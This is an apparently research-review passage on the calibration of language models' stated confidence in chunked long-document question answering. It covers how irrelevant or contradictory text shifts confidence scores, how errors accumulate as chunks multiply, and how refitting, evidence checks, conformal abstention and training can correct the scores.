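The most direct evidence comes from *Reasoning Shift*, which tested five recent models on mathematics and science problems, with and without 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays placed before the problem. On olympiad-level mathematics, the plays lowered every model's accuracy, from 82.8% to 80.3% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 73.8% to 64.0% for gpt-oss-120b. The models also reasoned less. Qwen3.5-27B averaged 28,771 tokens of reasoning without the plays and 16,415 with them. Mathematical lemmas and proofs had nearly the same effect as the plays on the two models tested with them, so the extra text did not have to be off-topic to have an effect.

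When the input included irrelevant text, Qwen3-32B reasoned less, mostly after it had found an answer. On MATH-500's competition problems, it reached its first candidate answer after about 700 tokens, compared with 800 without the irrelevant text. It then wrote about 1,700 more tokens, compared with 2,600. Much of the missing reasoning was checking, such as sentences beginning with "Wait" or "Alternatively".

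To see whether confidence changed too, the researchers took Qwen3-32B's reasoning on each problem, removed the last 64 tokens, and inserted a request for the model to rate its confidence on a ten-level scale, with "Almost certain" as the highest level. They repeated this with the same reasoning but different text before the problem, and then with only the first half of the reasoning. The table shows how often the model chose "Almost certain".

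| Irrelevant text before the problem | Nearly complete reasoning | First half of the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| 128 tokens | 68.0% | 50.3% |
| 16,000 tokens | 90.4% | 57.8% |

The reasoning was identical in each column, so it can't explain why confidence was higher with more irrelevant text. The effect was smaller on a scale from 0 to 99, where the share of top scores rose from 85.9% without irrelevant text to 90.4% with 16,000 tokens.

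This makes scores harder to compare across chunks. The last chunk of a document is usually shorter than the rest, so an answer from it could get a lower score than an equally good answer from a full-length chunk. But the experiment didn't measure calibration, and the higher scores may have been more accurate. MATH-500 is easy for current models, and the much smaller Olmo-3-7B got 95% of it right in the same paper, so most of Qwen3-32B's solutions were probably right and "Almost certain" was a reasonable rating. The same increase in scores on harder questions would make the model overconfident.

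Shorter reasoning could also weaken discrimination, since Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek's confidence separated right from wrong answers better after more reasoning. gpt-oss-120b wrote 51% less reasoning when the plays were present, both with the ordinary prompt and with one that demanded maximum effort.

Answer length also matters if the score comes from token probabilities. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) found that such scores drift as answers get longer, even when they are averaged over tokens to prevent this.

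No published study appears to have measured the calibration of chunk scores at different chunk lengths, so it is unclear whether a score of 4 out of 5 from a 2,000-token chunk means the same as a 4 from an 8,000-token one.

### What happens when there are more chunks?

High scores can become less reliable even if the model treats every chunk exactly as before. Suppose only one chunk contains the answer, and from that chunk the model gives a right answer with a high score 90% of the time. From each irrelevant chunk, it gives a wrong answer with a high score 1% of the time. With $n$ chunks, the share of high-scoring answers that are right is

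$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.01\,(n-1)}$$

| Chunks | Right high-scoring answers per 100 questions | Wrong high-scoring answers per 100 questions | Share of high-scoring answers that are right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 9 | 91% | 86% |
| 40 | 90 | 39 | 70% | 74% |
| 160 | 90 | 159 | 36% | 45% |

The last column assumes that the reducer picks at random when several answers have high scores.

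An answer with a high score has a 91% chance of being right with 10 chunks but a 36% chance with 160, because the same model has more opportunities to produce a wrong answer. Similarly, when a disease is rare, even an accurate screening test gives more false alarms than correct detections, because so many of the people tested are healthy.

A developer who checked the scores only on short documents would overestimate their accuracy on long ones. If high-scoring answers were right 91% of the time with 10 chunks, they would be right only 36% of the time with 160. To keep accuracy at 91% with 160 chunks, the model would have to give a high-scoring wrong answer on only about one irrelevant chunk in 1,770, instead of one in 100.

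The calculation depends on the answer appearing in a single chunk. If one chunk in ten contains it, the share of right answers stays at 91% however long the document is. Mistakes may also cluster, as when many chapters of *Great Expectations* suggest Miss Havisham. For a given error rate, clustering doesn't change the overall share of right answers, but fewer questions have a wrong answer competing with the right one. On those questions, the wrong answer is repeated and so is harder to outvote.

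The 1% error rate is only an illustration, and the real rate depends heavily on the task. Zhou and colleagues hid one fact in up to 1.28 million tokens of unrelated text (at least 160 chunks for Llama3-70B), and LLM×MapReduce could still find it. The irrelevant chunks in that test contain nothing resembling the hidden fact, so little in them would lead the model to guess. A novel with several plausible benefactors, or a contract with several notice periods, gives the model many more chances to be wrong.

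More chunks also give the reducer a longer list of notes to compare. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025) studied a similar comparison. Four models labelled tweets about disasters, then had to find the 20% of labels most likely to be wrong so that a person could check them. The model either scored each label in a separate call or read 25, 50 or 100 labelled tweets at once and picked the labels it was least sure about. The researchers repeated each list in ten different orders and took a majority vote.

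The table shows GPT-4o's average accuracy across disasters, assuming the person corrects every mistake among the selected labels. The figures for random selection can be calculated from the model's original accuracy.

| How GPT-4o selected labels to check | Two categories | Five categories |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 73.8% | 90.9% |
| Random selection | 79.1% | 92.7% |
| Separate scores | 86.8% | 96.5% |
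| Picks from lists of 25 | 89.2% | 95.7% |
| Picks from lists of 100 | 89.3% | 95.2% |

When GPT-4o picked tweets from a list, its selections were about as good as those based on scoring each tweet separately, but they depended on the order of the list. With two categories and lists of 100 tweets, agreement between orders ranged from 0.26 to 0.69 across disasters, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The weaker models often returned the wrong number of tweets or altered their IDs, and some of their selections from lists were no better than random. Selecting tweets by their separate scores beat random selection in 63 of 64 combinations of model and disaster.

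These results support scoring each chunk in its own call. They also suggest that a reducer with many notes might choose a different answer if the notes were in a different order. Running the reducer twice with the notes shuffled would test this with little extra compute.

### How long should the chunks be?

Longer chunks can make a model less accurate, but using shorter ones creates more opportunities for mistakes. In the calculation above, splitting every chunk in half roughly doubles the number of irrelevant chunks. If each chunk contained half as much misleading text and the model therefore made half as many high-scoring mistakes per chunk, the two changes would cancel out. Shorter chunks therefore help only if they reduce mistakes across the whole document or make the model better at recognising the right answer.

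Zhou and colleagues tested chunks of 500 to 6,000 tokens on InfiniteBench's open questions, using Llama3-70B. Longer chunks generally gave better final answers, though each increase helped less than the one before. The researchers attribute this to the extra context in each chunk. But a text of 120,000 tokens makes 240 of the shortest chunks and only 20 of the longest, so fewer false answers could explain part of the improvement. The researchers measured only final answers, so the results don't show whether the confidence scores became more reliable.

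The task, aggregator and model factors from Xu and colleagues help to separate these effects. Taking the negative logarithm of each factor, $\mathcal{L} = -\log \rho$, turns their product into a sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{system}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{aggregator}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{model}}$$

Longer chunks can increase the model loss because the extra text leads the model to make more errors. Shorter chunks can increase the task loss by separating related evidence, and the aggregator loss by giving the reducer more results to merge.

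Xu and colleagues also show that chunking eventually beats a single call, assuming that the single call's loss grows faster than in proportion to the document's length and the chunked system's loss grows only in proportion to it. The chunked system can still become inaccurate on long documents, even when it beats the single call. If it kept 90% of the ideal score at 128,000 tokens and its loss grew in proportion to length, it would keep 81% at 256,000 tokens and 43% at 1,024,000.

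In experiments on 128,000-token inputs, the best chunk length depended on both the model and the task. For open questions, it was 32,000 tokens for GPT-4o mini and 16,000 for Llama-3.1-70B. For summaries, Llama did best with 8,000. In four of six cases, a length chosen by testing on only five documents matched the best score. This is a practical way to choose a length, but the system did not use confidence scores, and the length that gives the best answers may not give the most reliable scores.

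### What do irrelevant and contradictory passages do to confidence?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages and a model answers from them. They tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Each model read three Wikipedia passages, reasoned step by step, and stated an answer and its confidence.

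Averaged over the question sets, the ECE was between 0.41 and 0.58 for every combination of model and search program. The average AUROC was only 0.55 to 0.68, so the scores were also poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Calibration was best on StrategyQA, with an average ECE of 0.22, and worst on Bamboogle, at 0.65. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions, so even a guess is right about half the time, which limits how overconfident a model can be.

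Real searches don't show which kind of passage causes the trouble, so Liu and colleagues built controlled inputs. They started with one passage that supported the right answer, then added two passages of a single kind, written by Gemini 2.5 Pro:

- irrelevant passages, which had nothing to do with the question
- relevant passages, which were on the same topic but didn't contain enough information to answer it
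- counterfactual passages, which supported a wrong answer.

This test used Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. Adding passages, whether relevant or irrelevant, raised average confidence even though they contained no further evidence for the answer. This matches the Shakespeare result, in which irrelevant text raised confidence in identical reasoning. Both kinds of passage also lowered the AUROC, irrelevant ones more so, which means the scores became less useful for ranking answers.

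Counterfactual passages caused the largest increase in ECE. Liu and colleagues report increases of 31.6% for Llama and 35.1% for DeepSeek, but it is unclear whether these are relative changes or percentage points, because they use percentages for both elsewhere. The models picked one of the conflicting answers, and their average confidence stayed close to its level with the supporting passage alone.

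The contradiction may still have had some effect. Adding two irrelevant passages would have raised confidence, but adding two counterfactual ones left it about the same, so the conflict may have cancelled out an increase that the extra text would otherwise have caused. Even so, confidence responded far less than it should to a direct contradiction.

Stated confidence may be particularly insensitive to this kind of evidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that it changed during dialogues mostly in one model, Qwen2.5-7B, and that the changes depended on the number of turns, not on the evidence. P(True) responded mainly when a contradictory answer appeared in the dialogue. *CaliDist* (2026) adds misleading statements to the prompt, measures how stable the model's behaviour is, and adjusts the confidence accordingly. Adding one statement for each possible answer improved calibration substantially,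 but adding more sometimes made it worse.

### Can training make confidence less sensitive to noise?

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should respond to noisy passages. If passages contradict each other, the model should rely on what it learned in training. If some are irrelevant, it should ignore them. If none is helpful, it should again answer from its own knowledge. With $q$ as the question, $\mathcal{P}$ as the passages and $f$ as the model's answer and confidence together, the rules for contradictory and irrelevant passages are:

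$$\text{contradiction: } f(q, \mathcal{P}) \approx f(q, \varnothing), \qquad \text{irrelevant passages: } f(q, \mathcal{P}) \approx f(q, \mathcal{P} \setminus \mathcal{P}_{\text{irrelevant}})$$

To teach these rules, the researchers took questions from HotpotQA and gave each a mix of passages. The model wrote several responses to each question. In each, it judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed, then gave its answer and confidence. The researchers kept the responses that judged the passages correctly and applied the right rule, then chose the one whose confidence was closest to 100% if the answer was right or 0% if it was wrong. They trained each model on about 2,000 of these examples.

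The table averages the results over the four models and four question sets, with three passages of the controlled kind for each question.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.662 |
| Rules in the prompt, no training | 0.350 | 0.638 |
| Average confidence over three answers | 0.395 | 0.660 |
| Training on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.646 |
| Full NOVA training | 0.296 | 0.730 |

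Putting the rules in the prompt produced about half the improvement in ECE but slightly worsened AUROC. Fang and colleagues' record of past mistakes similarly lowered overconfidence without reliably improving the ranking. Full training improved both. Training on the answers and confidence scores alone did not help, which suggests the models benefited from learning to judge the passages first.

The improvement carried over to three question sets that were not in the training:

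| Question set | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| StrategyQA | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Bamboogle | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Liu and colleagues also tested the trained models with five passages instead of three, on Natural Questions and Bamboogle. The average ECE fell from 0.28 to 0.20. With passages from a real search program, it fell from 0.49 to 0.30 across all four datasets. The method therefore doesn't depend on artificial passages when it is used, although an average gap of 30 points between confidence and accuracy is still large. Accuracy stayed the same or improved for three of the four models.

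The evidence covers only small models and short answers. Training also requires access to the model's weights, which LLM×MapReduce was designed to do without.

Two of the rules would need to change for a chunked system. When a contract contains conflicting notice periods, the model should report the conflict, because it can't determine the right one from its training. It should return no answer, rather than guess, if a chunk doesn't mention notice. The rule about ignoring irrelevant passages transfers more easily, because an answer's score should not depend on how much unrelated text is in the same chunk.

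### Does reading the chunks separately protect the scores?

Reading chunks separately partly protects the model's confidence scores from irrelevant text. If a supporting passage and two irrelevant ones are in different chunks, the irrelevant passages can't raise the model's confidence in the supported answer. The call that reads the supporting passage is then closer to the condition with a single supporting passage, in which Liu and colleagues found the best calibration. The protection is partial because a chunk of several thousand tokens usually contains irrelevant text of its own.

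Reading chunks separately still requires a model call for each irrelevant passage, and the model should return no answer for these. Any answer it does give is a mistake that could receive a high confidence score. Reading separately therefore works best when the model can reliably recognise that a chunk has no answer. If it can't, a longer chunk that includes the right evidence might be safer, even if the extra text inflates the score.

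Contradictions are harder because a model that reads only one side sees no conflicting evidence that would lower its score, as with Pip's mistake about Miss Havisham. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, putting conflicting passages together did little to lower confidence, so reading them separately may hurt calibration less than one would expect. When the passages are read separately, the reducer can work out which one to believe only if the notes include the details that settle the conflict.

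Liu and colleagues' controlled passages could be used to test this directly, by having the same model read each set once in a single call and once in separate calls followed by a reducer. Comparing the final accuracy and the confidence scores would show whether the benefit of isolating noise outweighs the harm of hiding contradictions between passages from the model.

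## What can correct or replace the model's own score?

Before replacing the model's scores, a developer can test how well they work by labelling a sample of chunk answers for whether each is right for the whole document and whether its own chunk supports it. If the question is who gives Pip his money in *Great Expectations*, "Miss Havisham" from an early chapter is wrong but well supported, while a name guessed from a chapter that never mentions the money is wrong and unsupported. Checking answers against their chunks can remove guesses but not well-supported mistakes, so the choice of remedy depends partly on how common each kind is.

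### How can a developer test the scores?

The test should use only questions where the chunks' answers conflict, since scores can't change the choice when they agree. The developer measures within-question discrimination, which is how often a right answer scores higher than a wrong answer to the same question, counting ties as half. At 50%, the scores are useless for choosing between chunks.

The next step is to plot accuracy against score, with a separate line for each task and for short, medium and long documents. If the lines coincide, a score of 4 corresponds to the same accuracy for every task and document length. If the lines all rise but at different heights, the scores rank answers well within each group, but each group needs its own correction. A flat line means the scores contain no information about accuracy, so correcting them won't help.

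Good scores can still have no effect on the reducer. To measure their effect, the developer saves the chunk notes and runs the reducer on four versions that differ only in their scores.

| Scores in the notes | What a better result with the original scores would show |
|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) |
| Removed | Including the score field helps, though perhaps only by changing how the model reads the notes |
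| The same on every note | The differences between scores help |
| Shuffled among the notes for each question | The reducer responds to which answer has which score |

The run with constant scores is the fairest test of whether the original scores help, because the prompt keeps its format and its instruction to weigh the scores. Shuffling is a more sensitive test of whether the reducer uses the scores, but it can make them look more useful than they are, because shuffled scores mislead a reducer that relies on them. Suppose the reducer gets 70% right with the original scores, 70% with constant scores and 60% with shuffled scores. It uses the scores, but they don't make it more accurate than it would be with the notes alone. If it got 70% in all three runs, it would probably not be using them.

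These comparisons need many questions because even perfect selection may correct fewer than one answer in ten, as Nautiyal and colleagues calculated for TriviaQA. Counting the questions on which two runs differ is more efficient. If the original scores correct 20 answers and make 10 correct ones wrong, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten. Running the reducer twice on identical notes also shows how many answers change through random variation alone.

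Gu, Partovi Nia and colleagues (2026), in *Pause and Reflect*, made a similar comparison with repeated answers to one prompt. They sampled 16 answers to each question, scored them with a separate model trained to rate responses, and compared a vote weighted by those scores with an equal vote. On GSM8K, weighting raised a small DeepSeek model's accuracy from 82.3% to 87.4% but lowered the larger Qwen3-14B's from 89.2% to 88.3%. Without the equal vote as a baseline, weighting would have seemed to help both models.

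### Refitting scores on labelled answers

If accuracy rises with the score, a developer can convert each score into the accuracy observed at that score. This requires labelled answers but no access to the model and no extra calls. The table gives an example with invented results for 200 chunk answers.

| Score out of 5 | Labelled answers | Right | Share right | Fitted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
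| 0 to 2 | 20 | 4 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 40% | 38% |
| 3.5 | 40 | 14 | 35% | 38% |
| 4 | 50 | 30 | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 40 | 34 | 85% | 85% |

The last column uses isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting function that never falls as the score rises. Answers marked 3.5 were right slightly less often than those marked 3, so the method merges the two groups. Using the fitted values can change the final answer. Suppose two chunks give the same answer with a score of 3 each, and a third chunk gives a different answer with a score of 5. The shared answer wins by 6 to 5 if the original scores are added, but loses by 0.85 to 0.76 if the fitted values are added instead.

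Platt scaling fits a smooth curve instead. It divides the score by its maximum to get $c$, then fits two numbers, $a$ and $b$:

$$\hat{c} = \sigma\left(a \log\frac{c}{1-c} + b\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

As with the log-odds voting rule, scores at the ends of the scale have to be moved slightly inwards first. Temperature scaling is simpler but has no $b$, so it can't lower a confidence from above 50% to below it. This makes it a poor choice for long documents, where most high-scoring chunk answers may be wrong.

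*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) compared these methods on 11 open models with up to 14 billion parameters, and used 200 labelled multiple-choice questions for each correction. For Gemma3-1B on ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.687 to 0.262, and Platt scaling lowered it to 0.030. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), Platt scaling similarly reduced the ECE of Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008.

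But Gemma3-1B's AUROC was 0.516, close to chance, and Platt scaling did not change it. Shen proves that no strictly increasing map can change the ranking of the scores. Isotonic regression can remove useful distinctions, as with the merged scores above. In Shen's tests, it reduced the number of distinct confidence values from an average of 20.2 to 5.3.

The proof covers a single map applied to every answer. Separate maps for different kinds of chunk can change the order of the answers, which a reducer needs when scores aren't comparable. In the earlier example, a wrong answer from narrative text outscored a right one from dialogue. Using a separate map for each kind of text would put the right answer first.

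### When does the map need refitting?

A map can become wrong when the task or the model changes. Shen chose confidence thresholds on ARC-Challenge that were meant to keep errors below 20% of answers given, then applied them to TruthfulQA. All five models exceeded that limit by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) found in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* that transfer can also work in only one direction. They refitted scores based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, an isotonic map fitted on GSM8K lowered the ECE by 0.209 on GSMHard, a version with harder numbers, but a map fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE by 0.189 on GSM8K. Applying Qwen3-4B's GSM8K map to Llama's scores on GSM8K raised the ECE by 0.458.

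About 50 labelled answers were enough for a large improvement when the task and model stayed the same. The harder question set needed fewer, because a random sample of easy questions contains few mistakes to learn from. A developer with little time for labelling could label chunk answers from questions where the chunks conflict, though a calibration map fitted only on those answers would underestimate accuracy on the other questions.

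A map also needs refitting when the number of chunks changes, as in the earlier calculation, where the accuracy of high-scoring answers fell from 91% with 10 chunks to 36% with 160. If exactly one chunk contains the answer and the error rate per irrelevant chunk stays the same, the developer can correct the odds without new labels:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{\text{old number of irrelevant chunks}}{\text{new number of irrelevant chunks}}$$

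The old odds are 10 to 1, and multiplying them by 9/159 gives 0.57 to 1, or a probability of 36%. Real documents may not meet those conditions, so labeling some answers from documents of the new length is safer. Shen's experiments used multiple-choice questions and Ma and colleagues' used mathematics problems, so neither shows how well a refitted map works on chunk answers.

### Checking the answer against its source

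A second model call can reread the chunk and assess the evidence. An entailment check tests whether the chunk supports a particular answer. A sufficiency check ignores the proposed answer and tests whether the chunk contains enough information to answer the question. Either check doubles the number of input tokens, as P(True) does.

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a text as sufficient if some plausible answer follows from the information in it. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one example in its prompt, agreed with human labels of sufficiency on 93% of 115 difficult cases. The full texts did not fit in the context window of FLAMe, a smaller model, so the researchers split them into 1,600-token chunks and had it judge each one. They counted a text as sufficient if any of its chunks was, which agreed with the human labels 88% of the time.

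This is close to what a chunked system needs, but the researchers used the chunk ratings only to label the whole text, not to choose between chunk answers. The definition also allows a sufficient text to contain a wrong answer. The chapter in which Pip names Miss Havisham could be rated sufficient, and so could both contract clauses with different notice periods. Joren and colleagues say that contradictory information can make a text insufficient, but checking chunks separately would never reveal a contradiction between them.

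A sufficiency rating works better alongside the model's confidence than in place of it. The larger models in the study correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions whose texts were insufficient, partly from what they had learned in training, so rejecting all of those answers would lose many right ones. Joren and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted errors from both the rating and the model's own confidence. On HotpotQA, this raised the accuracy of Gemma 27B's answers by more than 10% when it answered only the questions with the lowest predicted risk of error. On MuSiQue, the rating received no weight in Gemma's regression, so the result was the same as with confidence alone. The open models' confidence came from 20 sampled answers per question followed by repeated judgements, which would take a lot of computation to do for every chunk.

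Partial evidence is a harder test than no evidence. In *CLADE* (2026), three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters read pages that named only the broader category the answer belonged to. OLMo 2 declined to answer 18.1% of the time on these pages, compared with 45.0% on pages that didn't mention the answer at all. Across the three models, only 45.5% to 59.4% of the answers given from the partial pages were right. Some of the effect came from the questions, which were harder even without a page. After correcting for that, Qwen2.5-7B showed almost no difference between the two kinds of page.

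Telling the model to abstain doesn't fully solve the problem. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tested small models on passages in which researchers had replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), which reviews this line of work, reports that an explicit instruction to abstain helps when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading. A chunk that states a false belief is misleading evidence.

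The method in *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) might do better with such chunks. The model suggests several times what information the text lacks, then checks the suggestion against the text. For an early chapter of *Great Expectations*, it might suggest that nobody has confirmed who is paying for Pip. That would be a good reason to lower the score, but the method takes several calls per chunk.

Training can also teach a model to wait for enough evidence. Sato, Tanaka and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA*, prepared four versions of the evidence for each of 2,400 questions, ranging from irrelevant to more than sufficient. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to abstain on the first two and answer on the others. It began answering at the right point for 80.7% of test questions, compared with 78.1% for an existing method that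 trains a special rejection token. On separate unanswerable questions, it gave unsupported answers 9.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for the existing method. These gains are small, and the new method was more likely to lose a right answer when given extra evidence.

In a chunked system, a model that abstains should still return any relevant facts. If two chunks each contain half the evidence, neither is sufficient alone, but the reducer needs both. LLM×MapReduce ignores notes marked "[NO INFORMATION]", so a stricter sufficiency check could discard those facts.

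Checking the final answer against the whole document avoids some of these problems. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) built a small classifier that reads up to 32,000 tokens and marks unsupported words in an answer. On 337 documents averaging 17,500 tokens, it found 55% of the unsupported content the researchers had inserted, while a version that read documents truncated to 8,000 tokens found 6%. It took 63 milliseconds for a 24,000-token input. The researchers argue that separate checks on each chunk fail when evidence spans several sections or the checks disagree. But this experiment compared full reading with truncated reading, not with chunk-by-chunk checks.

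A program can do part of the checking without a model. For example, Knafou and colleagues' system for answering questions about films verified that each quotation appeared in its passage.

### Declining to answer, with a guarantee

The system can return no answer when the evidence remains unclear, but it is hard to decide how much confidence to require. Gu and colleagues use conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses labelled questions to set a threshold that limits how often the system gives a wrong answer.

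Their system takes the winning answer's share of the weighted vote as its confidence and answers only if that share exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. Raising $\lambda$ can turn wrong answers into abstentions but can never create new wrong answers. With $n$ labelled questions and a target error rate $\alpha$, the program picks the lowest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{\text{wrong answers given}}{n} \le \alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{n}$$

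For 200 labelled questions and a 10% target, the right-hand side is 0.0955, so at most 19 wrong answers may pass the threshold. This limit is slightly below 10% to account for the next question, whose answer is unknown. The chance that the system answers that question wrongly is then at most 10%, averaged over possible sets of labelled questions.

This holds even when the confidence scores are poor, because a system with useless scores can meet the target by rarely answering. The labelled questions and the new one must be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them was equally likely. Random questions from the same collection of documents meet this condition, but it fails if the collection shifts from short contracts to long ones.

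The guarantee also limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. On the hardest MATH problems with Qwen3-8B, the system met the 10% target by this measure, answering 9.4% of all questions incorrectly. But it answered only 55% of the questions, so about 17% of its answers were wrong.

Shen's procedure limits the error rate among the answers given, which is closer to what most users want, but this limit is harder to meet. With 200 labels and 95% confidence, the procedure approved three of 22 combinations of model and task for a 20% limit and none for a 10% limit. One of those combinations got only 8.1% of its answers wrong on the test questions, but 200 labels were too few to certify it at 10%.

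In Gu and colleagues' experiments, better scores mainly let the system answer more questions. With a 10% target, the small DeepSeek model answered 95% of GSM8K questions using the weighted vote and 84% using the equal vote. Accuracy on the questions it answered was about 90% in both cases.

The guarantee failed badly when the researchers changed the task. With a threshold set on GSM8K for a 5% error rate, Gemma-4-E4B gave wrong answers to 34.1% of questions on the harder MATH set. With a threshold set on MATH, it answered no GSM8K questions. Resetting the threshold with 25 labelled questions from the new task brought errors below a 10% target in all six combinations of model and transfer direction, but Gemma then answered only 19% of MATH questions.

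No threshold can remove a wrong answer that has unanimous support. On 35 of 1,300 MATH questions, all 16 responses from Qwen3-14B agreed on an answer that was marked wrong. The automatic grader had rejected a right answer in at least 24 of these cases, but the threshold still had to account for them. At a 2% target, the system declined every question in 90% of the trials. A chunked system could have the same difficulty with real mistakes, such as when the answers from ten chapters all wrongly name Miss Havisham.

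Gu and colleagues combined repeated answers to one prompt, not answers from separate chunks. The method should extend to chunks if each labelled example is a question with its whole document and the system's final answer. Using individual chunk answers as the examples would be a mistake, because chunks from one document share its errors. Meeting a 5% target takes at least 19 labelled questions, and many more if the system is to answer often. When the system declines to choose, it can still show the user the conflicting passages.

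### Training the model to state better confidence

A developer with access to the model's weights can train the score directly. ConfTuner does this by changing the loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, start from the probabilities $q_i$ that the model assigns to each possible confidence from 0 to $N = 100$. If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

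$$\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{N} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{N}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer and is 70% likely to write "90" as its confidence and 30% likely to write "50". Its loss is $0.7 \times 0.81 + 0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.642$. Moving probability to lower numbers reduces the loss. Over many questions, the model minimizes its loss by stating the number closest to its actual chance of being right. The method uses only a record of whether each answer was right, so it does not require sampling many answers to estimate a target.

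The researchers trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on four other datasets, covering trivia, mathematics, implicit reasoning and common misconceptions. The last two columns show the average published ECE across those four datasets.

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other sets, before | Other sets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
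| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |

The improvement carried over to tasks outside training, but it was much smaller there for Llama and Ministral. Qwen remained badly calibrated even on HotpotQA. AUROC also improved for all three models, which refitting with a single map could not have achieved.

Reinforcement learning lets the model write complete answers and rewards the better ones. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, gave a reward of $2p - p^2$ for a right answer with stated confidence $p$, and $-p^2$ for a wrong one. If the answer has a chance $a$ of being right, the average reward is

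$$a(2p - p^2) - (1-a)p^2 = 2ap - p^2$$

which is highest at $p = a$. On questions of fact, the ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The Brier score fell from 0.504 to 0.166. Always stating the average accuracy would have scored 0.230, so the model had learned to give different scores to right and wrong answers.

This kind of training can stall if the model starts with very uniform scores. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, examined three reasoning models and found that fewer than 5% of responses stated a confidence below 0.5. Reinforcement learning learns only from responses the model actually produces. If $\pi_i$ is the probability of stating confidence $c_i$, $u_i$ is its average reward and $J$ is the average over all values, the training signal for that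 confidence is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i - J)$$

Reinforcement learning does little to teach a model to state 40% confidence if the model states it only once in a thousand responses, even when 40% is correct. After training with one reinforcement learning method, RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Before reinforcement learning, the proposed remedy, CalibSFT, trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The researchers sample 50 responses to each question. They set the target confidence for a right response halfway between the question's success rate and 1, and for a wrong response halfway between the success rate and 0. For a question with a 60% success rate, the targets are 0.8 and 0.3. The training set has equal numbers of examples for each target, and the model learns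 reasoning only from the right responses.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Maths ECE | Maths AUROC | Other tasks ECE | Other tasks AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.142 | 0.799 | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

All the training questions were mathematical. On the other tasks, which included trivia and reading comprehension, CalibSFT alone improved calibration but worsened the ranking. Adding it before reinforcement learning improved both measures for all five methods tested. The targets for right and wrong answers to the same question differ by 0.5, which is the kind of difference a reducer needs, but the researchers measured AUROC across questions, not within them. The method required 50 responses per question, and the training ran on eight graphics processors.

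A smaller experiment shows that the choice of training examples can easily ruin the result. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained the model to state a confidence based on how many were right. To avoid teaching the model wrong answers, the preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right. But nearly all of those had a target confidence of 95%, so the model saw almost no examples of low confidence. After training, its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, and under the plan's rules the study should have stopped at that point.

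In an exploratory follow-up with all 2,000 questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774. A control with shuffled confidence targets stayed at 0.501, so learning the format alone did not explain the gain. Accuracy still fell, to 49.7%. The model also stated either 5% or 95% confidence almost every time. It was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. A simple refit would correct those two values, but answers from conflicting chunks would often tie at 95%.

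On MMLU, which was not in the training, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but changes in answer format make that hard to interpret. The program could read only 66 of the control model's 498 answers, compared with 470 from the model with real targets. The experiment ran on a single consumer graphics card, so repeating it with other models would take little computing power.

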